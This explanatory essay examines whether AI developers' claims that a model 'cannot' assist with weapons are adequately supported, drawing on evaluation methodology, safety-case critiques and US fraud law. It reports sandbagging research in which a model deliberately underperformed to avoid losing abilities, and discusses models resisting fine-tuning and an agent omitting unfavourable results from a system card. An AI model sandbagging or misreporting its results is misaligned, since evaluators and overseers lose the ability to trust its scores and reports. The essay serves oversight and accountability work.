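1. The tasks stand for the danger, so a model that can't do them can't do the harmful thing either.
2. The model failed the tasks.
3. The testers' elicitation was good enough that an able model would have succeeded.
4. The model was not underperforming on purpose.
5. Therefore, the model lacks the dangerous ability.

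Clymer and colleagues add that the model must stay incapable for as long as people use it. They also point out that a developer can show that a model has an ability just by demonstrating it, while a failure could always have an explanation other than inability.

Testers can't safely ask a model to build a weapon, so they use substitutes, such as questions about weapon development. A substitute supports an inability claim only if building the weapon requires the ability it tests. The tasks also have to cover the ways someone might use the model. If all 50 tasks in the worked example are about designing a pathogen, they don't test whether the model could help an amateur rescue a failed cell culture. Clymer and colleagues accept that testers will always miss some strategies, but ask that they be about as good at finding strategies as real attackers would be.

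What counts as failing can also be unclear. The model in the worked example solved 5 of the 50 tasks, but the average doesn't show which ones. If one of them was the step where amateurs usually fail, that success might matter more than the 45 failures.

Clymer and colleagues set a much higher standard for elicitation than one attempt without tools. They say testers should do the tasks themselves, fine-tune the model on those demonstrations and see whether it still fails. Even this can miss an ability, because the model might be able to do the task by a different method from the one demonstrated, the training might go wrong, or there might be too few examples. If reinforcement learning fails to produce the ability, that is weaker evidence that the model lacks it, because this kind of training mostly strengthens behaviour that the model already produces by chance.

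An inability claim can also become false after publication if someone builds a better scaffold or retrains a model whose weights are public. Clymer and colleagues therefore recommend a margin of safety. If a model fails even much easier versions of the tasks, a new scaffold is unlikely to make it dangerous. In the worked example, the model's 10% score left an apparent margin of 20 percentage points below the 30% threshold, but allowing ten attempts per task raised the score above the threshold.

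As models improve, fewer inability claims will hold. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability claims until models eventually crossed the dangerous thresholds. That has partly happened. OpenAI treats GPT-5.6 as High in biology, and Anthropic thinks Mythos 5.1 may have crossed CB-1, so both companies now make their inability claims about the next threshold.

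Claims that a model cannot do something need hard tests to support them, and such tests are running short. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June, it chose 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but the model did too well for the tasks to provide one. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

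### When a model underperforms on purpose

Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. A model might do it because it has learned, from its training or from documents in the test, that a high score will have consequences it would avoid. In December 2024 Apollo Research reported an experiment in which models took an arithmetic test after reading that a high score would lead the developer to remove their arithmetic skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 99% to 34%. The set-up was artificial because the researchers supplied the incentive, but it showed that a model can score well below its ability.

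Sandbagging undermines an inability claim more than weak elicitation does. Weak elicitation usually lowers scores on all tasks, and testers can often fix it with more effort. A sandbagging model can do badly only on the dangerous tasks, and its good scores on ordinary tasks make the test seem sound. The model must usually recognise that it is being tested, so evaluation awareness makes sandbagging easier.

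Fine-tuning is the main check here too. If a model can do a task but is deliberately underperforming, a little training on correct answers should raise its score quickly, whereas a model that lacks the ability would have to learn it from scratch. Clymer and colleagues warn that a sufficiently advanced model might resist the training, and that researchers don't yet have a good understanding of when fine-tuning works.

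An easier check is to give the model harmless tasks of similar difficulty. If the model in the worked example solved 60% of ordinary biology tasks and 10% of the dangerous ones, lack of skill would not explain the gap well. Refusals or sandbagging might explain it, but in either case the developer should not write that the model "cannot" do the dangerous tasks.

Developers may also answer the worry about sandbagging with evidence that the model is well aligned and so has no reason to hide anything. This becomes circular if the developer also argues that misalignment would do little harm because the model isn't capable enough, since each argument then assumes the other. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic starts its case on misalignment with the claim that its models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" (roughly, the ability to do harmful things unnoticed). Anthropic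 lists among the report's limitations that these capabilities might be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than it believes.

A developer doesn't have to discuss sandbagging every time it publishes a low score, especially for a weak model, but it does if it has seen signs of sandbagging. If the model wrote about keeping its score down in its reasoning on some runs, the developer would be telling a half-truth if it left this out of the model card and wrote that the model "cannot" do the task.

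### What error bars leave out

In the worked example, the model solved none of the 20 hardest tasks with one attempt each. If its chance of success on each task is p, the probability that it fails all 20 is (1 − p)<sup>20</sup>. This is 5% when p is about 14%, so the result is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a success rate of up to 14% on tasks of that kind. Lowering this upper bound to 5% would require 59 failures in a row, and lowering it to 1% would require 299.

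A 14% success rate is the chance of success on a single attempt. If that chance is the same on every task, someone who tries ten times has a 1 − 0.86<sup>10</sup>, or 78%, chance of at least one success. The statement "The model solved none of the hardest tasks" can therefore be true of a model that would usually solve at least one for a user who tried ten times.

The result on the full test has the same weakness. The model reached 38% with ten attempts, even though the 95% interval around 5 out of 50, about 3% to 22%, is entirely below the 30% threshold. A developer relying on that interval might wrongly think it had shown with statistical confidence that the model was below the threshold.

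The interval is a valid estimate of how the model would do on similar tasks with one attempt and no tools, allowing for luck in the sample. It doesn't allow for the chance that one attempt was too few, that the tasks were badly chosen or that the model was holding back. A larger test would make this worse, because the interval would look more precise. If the model had solved 50 of 500 tasks, the interval would run from about 8% to 13%, even further from 38%.

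Suppose a developer thinks, before testing, that there is a 50% chance the model has a dangerous ability and a 10% chance the test has a flaw that would make even an able model fail every task. The model then fails 1,000 tasks. The sampling bound on its success rate is about 0.3%, but the chance that the model has the ability and the test missed it is (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5), or about 9%. Failing another 10,000 tasks under the same conditions would leave that 9% unchanged. Only a different kind of test could reduce it, such as one with fine-tuning or a new group of testers.

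A developer that publishes "10% (95% interval 3–22%)" has therefore disclosed only the smaller uncertainty. A non-specialist could easily mistake the interval for the full range of what the model might do. The developer can prevent this by adding a note such as "the interval covers sampling error only", or by publishing scores from several levels of effort. In the worked example, readers would have learned more from the spread between the two set-ups than from any interval around one of them.

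### Finding no problems is not a design argument

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think the whole approach is too weak. They work in safety assurance, the field that produced safety cases for nuclear plants and aircraft. They say most AI safety cases treat a system as safe because its developer could not find anything wrong with it at release, and they argue that no other safety-critical industry would accept that. An aircraft is safe to fly, they write, because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

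They also criticise a published template for arguments that a model lacks dangerous cyber abilities. The template rests its claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly on evidence, without arguing why the evidence is enough. The system card in the worked example likewise doesn't explain why a figure of 10% supports the word "cannot".

The comparison with aircraft is somewhat unfair to AI developers. An engineer can calculate from a wing's design how much load it will bear, but nobody can work out from a training plan exactly what a model will be able to do, so developers have to rely more on tests. Clymer and colleagues do suggest a partial substitute, predicting a model's abilities from the computation used to train it.

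Still, the criticism points to evidence that developers could use more often. Feakins and colleagues mention changing a model's training to limit what it can do with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer that removed the relevant papers from the training data would have reason to expect the model to fail a test, and a failure would confirm that prediction. The developer in the worked example has only the failures. It trained a general model on whatever data it could get and then inferred from one weak test that the model lacked a particular ability.

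Feakins and colleagues also insist that a safety case should last from the start of development until the system is retired. That is a high standard for a document published on release day, but it fits the way people use system cards. An official may read "cannot" a year later, when the model has better tools and users have had more practice with it. A developer can avoid misleading that reader by dating the claim and naming the set-up tested.

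### A correct conclusion on inadequate grounds

Anthropic concluded in its August report that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour. In October, METR published an outside assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

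METR's review was fairly light because it was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR's agreement is also weaker support than it looks, because "the capabilities were limited" is itself a claim about what the model cannot do.

METR had found a similar problem earlier in the year with Anthropic's argument that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

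A conclusion can mislead even if it is probably true, because a safety claim tells readers what the developer concluded and also gives them an impression of how well the developer knows it. Suppose a long independent study later showed that the model in the worked example really was useless to weapon makers, as "cannot meaningfully assist" implied. An official who read the claim at the time may still have decided not to pay for independent tests, believing that the developer had already done the work. The claim happened to be true this time, but if the developer uses the same weak test on its next model, the same assurance may be false.

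Weak grounds for a claim are much less likely to mislead readers who can see them. Anthropic laid out its reasoning claim by claim, used graded terms such as "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely", and published a list of limitations. A specialist who thinks the argument fails can therefore explain where, as METR did. A bare statement that a model "cannot" do something gives specialists no reasoning to examine. The quoted criticism is also about confidently ruling out misalignment, which is a stronger claim than saying the risk was low.

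More seriously, examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Developers can have good reason to withhold such examples, which may show attackers how to avoid detection. But if the public evidence makes a safeguard look stronger than the full evidence does, the developer should adjust the public conclusion or tell readers that the withheld evidence is less favorable. It can do either without revealing the examples.

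A developer's conclusion about risk can also be sound when its conclusion about capability is doubtful. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more access to Anthropic's data, again endorsed the conclusion that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Under a law about compliance with a developer's own framework, an error about the threshold could be material even if nobody was in danger.

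### Acting on what a developer can't rule out

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it did not claim that the model was unable to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It had clearly ruled out this ability in earlier models but could no longer do so. Although it had not established that Claude Opus 4 had the ability, it applied the stronger safeguards that its framework required for models that did.

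A developer that releases a model with light safeguards unless tests show danger benefits from weak tests. Applying strong safeguards unless tests rule out danger reverses the burden of proof. A weak test then leaves the uncertainty, and therefore the safeguards, in place, so the developer has a reason to test properly. The public statement is also easier to defend, since "we can't rule it out" needs much less evidence than "the model cannot do this".

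The approach works only if there are stronger safeguards to apply. For weapons, there were in 2025, when Anthropic could add filters and tighten security. The approach is harder to use for loss of control. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that companies' measures against that risk were badly underdeveloped, and that most companies described open research problems where they should have described safeguards. A developer without a reliable safeguard has to argue that the risk is low or delay the model. This may partly explain why Anthropic's 2026 report needed so much argument.

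Cautious wording can also mislead. In the worked example, if the developer knew about the 38% and its framework counts repeated attempts, writing "we cannot rule out that the model has reached our threshold" would understate what it knew. The sentence would also be useless as a warning if a developer wrote it about every model.

### The FTC's reasonable-basis rule

US advertising law already deals with claims that a company had no good grounds to make. In a 1972 case about Pfizer's sunburn treatment Un-Burn, the FTC announced that a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim about a product before it makes the claim. The FTC's 1984 policy statement on substantiation explained that consumers assume an advertiser has evidence for an objective claim, so the claim implies that the evidence exists. If the advertiser has no evidence, that implied claim is false, even if the product works.

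The amount of evidence an advertiser needs depends on the type of product and claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting proof, and what experts in the field consider reasonable. An advertiser that mentions a particular level of proof, as in "tests show", must have at least that level.

In April 2025, for example, the FTC accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the complaint, the company had built the detector for academic writing, and it was only 53% accurate on general text in independent tests. Workado had used results from one setting to make a claim about all settings, which is also the main fault in the worked example.

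The claim "cannot meaningfully assist" needs a lot of support under the FTC's factors. If false, it could contribute to mass deaths, and the missing test would have cost only about $5,000 (ten attempts at all 50 tasks, at AISI's cost per cyber run). Experts also know that repeated attempts can raise scores, but they disagree about how much testing is enough, which weighs against requiring so much support.

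The FTC's rule resembles *Omnicare*'s treatment of opinions, but the accuser has less to prove. Under *Omnicare*, investors must identify particular facts that the company left out, whereas the FTC can win by showing that the company's evidence was inadequate when it spoke. If nobody had run the ten-attempt test, investors would have to argue that the company failed to disclose how little testing it had done, while the FTC could ask the company for its evidence.

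The FTC's rule applies to objective claims. Its 1983 statement on deception treats opinions much as *Omnicare* does, but an opinion can also be deceptive if the audience reasonably takes it for a statement of fact. Adding "we believe" to a claim about a model's abilities may therefore offer little protection when the readers are customers who can't judge the claim themselves.

A court applying SB 53 or the RAISE Act could borrow from either rule. The FTC's rule suits system cards better in one respect, because policymakers usually can't find out which tests a developer skipped. It is also harsher, because a developer could break the law with a true statement. A sensible compromise would require a reasonable basis for flat claims that a model "cannot" do something, and would judge opinions by whether the developer fairly described the basis for them.

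### Four wordings and the evidence they need

The wordings in the table run from the one that needs the most evidence to the one that needs the least.

| Wording | What the developer needs | If the developer knows about the 38% |
|---|---|---|
| "The model cannot meaningfully assist" | Well-chosen tasks, failure by a wide margin after fine-tuning and many attempts, checks for sandbagging, and allowance for later improvements | Unsupported |
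| "We believe the model is probably unable to meaningfully assist" | A sincere belief, evidence from more than one source, and disclosure of important contrary results | Misleading unless the card reports the 38% and explains it |
| "We tried hard to get the model to 30% and did not succeed" | Records of a serious effort by skilled testers | False |
| "The model did not reach 30% with one attempt per task and no tools" | The test records | True, but a half-truth if the card uses it to suggest safety |

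A claim that a model cannot do something covers every realistic user and method, so a single demonstration can refute it. The claim may be justified for a small, old model that fails even simple versions of the dangerous task. It would rarely be justified for a leading model in 2026, because such a model often succeeds at something close to that task.

METR's summary on Mythos 5 is a good example of the second wording. METR called the model "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR's tasks hadn't produced an upper bound, so it relied partly on the general trend in AI abilities and on a small amount of information from Anthropic. It disclosed all of this and added that a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information. Readers can therefore see that the opinion is tentative, whereas the words "likely unable"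 alone would have made it seem much better founded.

The third wording describes an attempt and its result. It needs less evidence than an opinion about the model's ability because it leaves open whether someone else might succeed.

The last wording is the safest but the least useful on its own. An official wants to know whether the model is dangerous, and a developer that reports only test conditions and scores leaves that question to people who know less about the model. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that companies rarely make structured claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. They would make even fewer if the law made them afraid to offer any opinion.

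A developer can add its opinion to the results. In the worked example, after reporting both scores, it could write, "We still think the model is unlikely to help an amateur much, because the tasks leave out the laboratory work."

The developer also has to keep the qualifications when it repeats the claim elsewhere. A researcher may write "did not, with one attempt and no tools" in the body of the card, an editor may shorten it to "was unable to" in the summary, and an executive may tell a reporter that the model "can't" do it. Each version needs more evidence than the one before, but all three are based on the same testing.

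## Knowing and reckless misstatement

An executive who tells a reporter that a model "can't" help with biological weapons may never have heard of the test that suggests otherwise, and the engineer who ran the test may never have read the interview. Under laws against fraud, liability depends on what each of them knew or suspected. Two versions of the worked example show the difference. In version A, staff ran the ten-attempt test, and the author of the system card had seen the 38% result before writing that the model "cannot meaningfully assist" with such weapons. In version B, nobody ran the test. Staff warned that ten attempts would raise the score, managers declined to try, and the developer published the same sentence. (Assume that the test would have shown 38%.)

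### Knowing the number and knowing what it means

A person who knowingly misleads must know the relevant fact and realise that it makes the statement false or misleading. Version A establishes only that the author knew the 38% figure. The author may have sincerely believed that counting a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded was far too generous, and left the figure out as a quirk of the scoring. If so, the author did not knowingly mislead anyone.

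To prove more, a regulator would look for a draft from which the author had deleted the 38%, or a message in which someone pointed out that the result would trigger stronger safeguards. The rest of the card can help too, because an author who reports ten-attempt scores on coding tests, where high scores attract customers, can't easily claim to distrust such scores in principle.

Section 1001, the federal crime of lying to the government, has the strictest knowledge requirement because the speaker must act "knowingly and willfully". Since 2014 the Justice Department has accepted that "willfully" here means the speaker knew the conduct was unlawful. If the author in version A told a federal testing agency that 10% was the model's best score, the test records would be strong evidence that the author knew the claim was false, and few jurors would believe that the author thought lying to the agency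 was lawful.

### Choosing not to find out

In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a company that had arranged not to learn of a patent. SEB had a US patent on a deep fryer that stays cool on the outside. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one locally that had no US patent markings and copied everything except its appearance. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents but didn't tell him about the copying, and he didn't find SEB's. SEB could win only if Pentalpha knew it was encouraging others to infringe a patent.

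The Court held that wilful blindness counts as knowledge. The defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately act to avoid learning of it. Being aware of a risk and indifferent to it is not enough. Pentalpha met both requirements. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that he could see no motive for withholding information from the lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

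In version B, the first requirement depends on exactly what the staff said. "Ten attempts would raise the score" is true of most tests. Suppose the managers thought it equally likely that the model had a 10% chance on every task, a 25% chance on 20 tasks, or certain success on the same 5 tasks each time. With ten attempts, the model would almost certainly pass more than 15 tasks under either of the first two patterns, so the managers would have put the chance of crossing the threshold at about two-thirds. Courts have not attached a number to "high probability", but two-thirds might qualify, while a vague expectation of a slightly higher score would not.

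The second requirement is harder to meet, because declining a test is less active than hiding a fact from a lawyer. Simons (2022) argues that *Global-Tech* glosses over differences between lower courts, some of which don't require proof that the defendant deliberately avoided the truth. Under the Supreme Court's wording, much would depend on how the managers refused. "We can't fit it in before Friday" sounds like ordinary scheduling. Cancelling a test that was already planned, or telling staff not to put the number in writing, looks much more like an action to avoid learning the result.

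Prosecutors have used a similar theory against someone who misreported safety inspections. In 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission demanded details of past inspections from the operators of reactors at risk of cracks in the nozzles that pass through the reactor lid. The operator of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio wanted to postpone a new inspection until the next refuelling. According to the Department of Justice's brief in *Geisen v. United States*, which gives the prosecution's side, David Geisen, an engineering manager, told the commission that earlier inspections had covered the whole lid, with deposits obscuring only four or five of the 69 nozzles. But the plant's videos could rule out suspicious deposits on only 28 nozzles in 1996, 18 in 1998 and 5 in 2000. Geisen later showed commission staff only the "good portions" of the videos. The commission let the plant keep running into February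 2002. Workers then found five cracked nozzles and a cavity where the lid's steel had corroded through to a thin layer of cladding.

At his trial under section 1001, Geisen admitted that he had given the commission false information but said he had relied on a colleague's review of the videos. He also admitted that he knew the review was unfinished when he gave one of the assurances. The judge told the jurors that they could find knowledge if Geisen was aware of a high probability that the statements were false and deliberately closed his eyes to it. Carelessness or foolishness was not enough, and good faith was a complete defence. The jurors convicted him on three counts, and the judge sentenced him to probation and a $7,500 fine.

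Like Geisen, the managers in version B gave an assurance before anyone had done the work to support it. But Geisen had better reason to doubt his assurance, since he knew that the plant's design restricted access to the lid and that deposits had blocked earlier inspections. He argued on appeal that prosecutors needed evidence that he had stayed ignorant in order to escape conviction. The Department of Justice replied that his reason didn't matter, and that someone who stays ignorant to get a particular decision from a regulator is just as guilty. By that reasoning, managers who skip a test to protect a release date are no better off than those who skip it for fear of a lawsuit.

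### Two meanings of recklessness

Version B fits recklessness more easily, because recklessness doesn't require a high probability or any effort to avoid the truth. In criminal law, a person is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Whether a risk is unjustifiable depends partly on the reason for taking it. The missing test would have cost about $5,000, so ignoring even a 10% chance of crossing the threshold would be hard to justify. If there was no time to run the test, the developer could still have written "did not, with one attempt and no tools" instead of "cannot", which required no further testing.

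In civil cases, recklessness has traditionally had a second, objective meaning. It includes running a risk so obvious that the defendant should have known about it, even if he didn't. Two Supreme Court cases show how much the choice between the subjective and objective meanings can matter when the rule the defendant is accused of breaking is unclear.

In the Supreme Court's *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), customers sued an insurer for not telling them that their credit reports had affected their premiums. Federal law required notice of an "increase" in a charge, and the insurer thought the first price it offered someone couldn't be an increase. The Court held that this reading was wrong but not unreasonable, because the text was unclear and neither the appeals courts nor the FTC had given authoritative guidance, so the insurer was not reckless. The Court added in a footnote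 that evidence of bad faith could not change this result, which meant that a company with a reasonable reading was protected whatever it privately believed.

In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023), the Supreme Court unanimously held that knowledge under the False Claims Act depends on what the defendant believed when it submitted the claim, even if someone else might have made the same mistake honestly. Two pharmacy chains had billed government health programmes that often paid no more than a pharmacy's "usual and customary" price. The chains ran discount schemes for years but reported their higher retail prices. The people suing them had evidence that the companies believed the discounted prices were the usual ones and tried to keep officials from finding out about them. A lower court had ruled for the companies because "usual and customary" could reasonably mean the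 retail price.

Suppose the framework in the worked example sets the threshold at 30% without mentioning the number of attempts. After a regulator finds the 38% result, the developer's lawyers argue that "30%" meant one attempt per task. That reading is reasonable, so under the reasoning in *Safeco* it would protect the developer even if its managers had always assumed that repeated attempts counted. Under *SuperValu*, an email recording that assumption could defeat the defence. *SuperValu* would apply directly if, for example, the developer billed a federal laboratory under a contract that required a model below the threshold.

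*SuperValu* seems the better guide for system cards. The insurer in *Safeco* had to interpret words that Congress wrote, but the developer of a system card chooses the threshold and the word "meaningfully" itself, so it has a weak claim to benefit from any ambiguity in terms it privately understood.

A subjective test can also help the accused, as the title of the law firm Stevens & Lee's *Supreme Court's Decision in SuperValu May Benefit Defendants in False Claims Act* suggests. A company that sincerely holds an unreasonable view has not knowingly lied. But the less reasonable the view, the harder it is to convince a jury that the company sincerely held it.

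### What investors have to prove

The Supreme Court held in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) that Rule 10b-5 requires intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, so negligence is not enough. The president of a Chicago brokerage had persuaded customers to put money into accounts that didn't exist, and he let nobody else open his mail. The customers sued the brokerage's auditors for failing to discover this practice. They lost because they accused the auditors of "inexcusable negligence" but not of fraud. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Court held that the SEC must also prove intent when it sues under Rule 10b-5.

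An outside evaluator who carelessly overlooked the developer's ten-attempt test would be in the same position as the auditors in *Hochfelder*, but the author in version A would not. Version B depends on whether recklessness is enough. *Hochfelder* left that question open, and most appeals courts now accept recklessness in a strict form. The speaker must have departed drastically from ordinary care, and the danger of misleading people must have been either known to the speaker or so obvious that the speaker must have been aware of it. A specific warning from staff is good evidence of that awareness.

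Investors must also get through the first stage of a lawsuit, usually before they can demand the company's documents. In the Supreme Court's *Tellabs, Inc. v. Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd.* (2007), shareholders accused a maker of network equipment of boasting about demand for its main product while that demand was collapsing. Congress requires such complaints to state facts supporting a "strong inference" of scienter. The Court held that the inference must be cogent and at least as compelling as any innocent explanation, so equally compelling explanations favour the investors. Investors don't have to show that an executive profited, though personal gain can weigh heavily towards a finding of scienter.

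A leaked draft with the 38% crossed out would easily be enough to avoid dismissal. If investors knew only that the model later proved dangerous, a judge would probably dismiss the case, because an honest belief in a weak test would be the more likely explanation. The Tellabs shareholders had to rewrite their complaint using 27 confidential sources. A state attorney general who can subpoena a developer's records before suing can start a case much more easily.

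Predictions get extra protection in securities cases because investors must show that the speaker actually knew the prediction was false. "No one will use this model to build a weapon" is a prediction, while "the model cannot meaningfully assist" describes the model as it is now. If a sentence does both, only the prediction is protected. The protection doesn't apply to statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so Anthropic could not rely on it for its IPO documents.

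### Evidence for each kind of omission

The table gives examples of evidence that would help to prove each state of mind for the four common defects in system cards.

| What the card leaves out | Evidence that the author knew | Evidence that the author or managers were reckless |
|---|---|---|
| How hard the testers tried | A draft from which the author removed the 38% | A staff prediction of a score above 30%, followed by a refusal to run a cheap test |
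| Unfavourable runs | Messages in which the author picks the lowest of five scores | Signs that the author suspected the team of rerunning only alarming results and didn't ask how many runs there were |
| Test conditions | A configuration file, sent to the author, showing that safeguards were on | A report of a fault in a similar set-up, which nobody followed up |
| The weak basis for "cannot" | A private message in which the author says the model probably could help | Objections from reviewers that one attempt can't support the word, which the author left unanswered |

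Knowledge is easiest to prove when someone omits unfavourable runs, because a person can't pick the lowest score without seeing the others. Harkonen's requests for new analyses were similar evidence that he knew the earlier results. The inference fails if software keeps only the final run and the author never learns that there were more.

Developers are most likely to make honest mistakes about test conditions, as Anthropic did when it believed its models had no internet access. A developer that repeated such a statement without checking after OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 would have been closer to reckless.

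Knowledge is hardest to prove for a claim that a model "cannot" do something, since people rarely write down that they disbelieve their own conclusions. A regulator may do better to challenge a supporting claim, such as that testing included "extensive elicitation", because the person who made it usually knows whether it is true.

### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

To determine whether a company knowingly made a false statement, courts have to decide whose state of mind counts as the company's. In *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs Inc* (2008), decided after the Supreme Court sent the case back, Judge Richard Posner imagined a clerk who accidentally overstates earnings. Managers pass the figure up in good faith, and the chief executive announces it. The managers may have been careless, but the company has not committed securities fraud, because nobody meant to deceive. For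 that kind of fraud, courts consider the state of mind of the people who made, ordered or approved the statement, or who supplied information for it, rather than adding up everything the staff knew. Appeals courts have also had to decide how much authority a person needs for their state of mind to count, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *Whose Mind Is It Anyway* (2010).

Investors do not always have to identify the person who acted knowingly or recklessly. Posner imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs when it had sold none. Officials who knew the claim was false would have had to approve such a dramatic announcement. He found it equally hard to believe that no senior manager at Tellabs knew about the collapse of a product that brought in more than half its sales. The same reasoning applies to a biology test important enough to determine whether a developer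 can release its flagship model, but not to a minor test that one team ran among hundreds.

In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit took a broader view of what a company knows. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer withdrew more than that in a single visit by presenting several smaller checks, and the bank filed no reports. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved the instruction, reasoning that companies divide up their work and shouldn't escape liability by dividing up knowledge too. Conviction also required that the bank acted wilfully, which the jury could infer from what LexPlug's case summary, *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A*, calls "flagrant organizational indifference" to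 its obligations.

Suppose an engineer at the developer sees the 38% but never reads the system card, while the card's author sees only the 10%. Under the collective-knowledge doctrine, the company knows both the result and the sentence it contradicts. Under Posner's approach, the company has not committed fraud unless someone who contributed to the card was dishonest or reckless. If the engineer sent the author only the 10% to protect the release, the company could be liable because of the engineer's conduct, although Posner didn't need to decide that point.

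Critics say that combining what different employees knew attributes to a company a guilty mind that no one in it had. In its brief in *Teamsters Local 445 v. Dynex Capital*, SIFMA, a securities industry group, argued that the doctrine would impose a duty of inquiry like that in negligence, and said seven other appeals courts had rejected it for securities fraud. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., set aside a False Claims Act verdict because the trial judge had let jurors combine employees' knowledge in this way. But a federal judge in California allowed the theory in the prosecution of Pacific Gas and Electric over a 2010 pipeline explosion, because the law had placed the safety duties on the company itself.

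That distinction makes sense for AI developers. If a law requires a company to collect and publish its test results, it is fair to hold the company responsible for results scattered among its teams. But combining what uninformed employees each knew does not show that any of them intended to deceive. The doctrine therefore suits a case about a missing risk summary better than a charge of fraud.

### Officers who sign

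After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress dealt with knowledge scattered across a company in another way. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify that, to their knowledge, each quarterly and annual report contains no materially false or misleading statement. They must also certify that they have set up controls to make sure important information reaches them. Section 906 requires a second certificate about the company's finances. An officer who signs it knowing it is false faces up to ten years in prison, or twenty if the act was wilful.

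The controls matter more than the signature, because an officer who must certify that bad news reaches senior management has a reason to ask for it. Many companies also require lower-level managers to sign similar statements. These certificates don't cover a system card, but a section 302 certificate would cover a claim from the card that the company repeated in its annual report.

A developer could adopt the same practice for evaluations. The head of each testing team would sign a statement that the card's author had received every result near or above a threshold, and a named executive would sign the card. In the example of the engineer and the author, someone would have had to report the 38% result or sign a false statement.

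Certification has limits too. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged under section 906. Five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the company's accounting fraud. Scrushy said they had kept it from him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him.

### Results that no person has read

These rules all assume that a person learned the result or chose not to learn it. Developers increasingly use AI agents to run tests and read the transcripts. A person would need about 77 working years to review the 9.2 million transcripts that Anthropic's scan flagged for Claude, at one minute each.

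Suppose an agent runs the ten-attempt test overnight and records 38% in a log that nobody opens. In ordinary legal terms, nobody at the company knows the result, because an AI system is not an employee and American law generally treats software as a tool of the people who use it. Singapore's highest court faced a related problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), in which trading software had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price. Most of the judges decided whether the software's owner knew of the other side's mistake by looking at what the programmer knew. That approach works for software that follows fixed rules, but it is less helpful for an agent that decides for itself which tests to run, since its programmer may have had no view about any of them.

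In deciding what a company knew, a court would do better to start from the moment the information reaches a person. If everything in a company's logs counted as known, the developers that record the most would face the greatest liability, and others would learn to delete their logs. If the agent sends the card's author a summary with the 38% in its first line, an author who claims not to have read it is unlikely to be believed. The claim is plausible if the result is on page 400 of an attachment.

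People can also set up a system to keep themselves ignorant. A manager might tell the agents to report a score only if it stays below 30%, or to delete failed safety tests before anyone reviews them. Such an instruction is a deliberate step to avoid learning a fact, much like Pentalpha's decision to keep its lawyer uninformed. The manager must also have believed that a high score was likely, so the same instruction would be weaker evidence of knowledge if the model was small and nobody expected it to do well.

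An agent might also write the system card and leave out the 38% result, and the executive who approves the card might not know the result exists. A law against knowing falsehoods would then probably cover nobody. The executive might still be reckless to approve the card without asking the agent for contrary results, particularly if earlier drafts had left some out. Asking takes a minute, so the volume of transcripts is a poor excuse for not doing it.

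### Should the law require knowledge?

The main argument for a knowing standard is that it protects developers who make honest mistakes. A developer that tests thoroughly will collect more results that conflict with its conclusions, and it might test less if a regulator could punish it whenever it resolved such a conflict wrongly. Proof of knowledge also identifies the conduct that most deserves punishment, which matters most when an individual could go to prison.

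But a recklessness standard, at least in its subjective form, also protects most honest errors. A developer that had never thought of repeated attempts would not be reckless, because it was unaware of the risk. Only those who saw a serious risk and published anyway, as in version B, would lose protection.

The main argument against a knowing standard is that it rewards companies for not testing their models. Suppose a company would have to spend $10 million on stronger safeguards if a test showed that its model crossed the threshold, and its managers put the chance of that at two-thirds. Running the test then has an expected cost of about $6.7 million, plus $5,000 for the test itself. If the law punishes only knowing falsehoods, the company faces no penalty for skipping the test.

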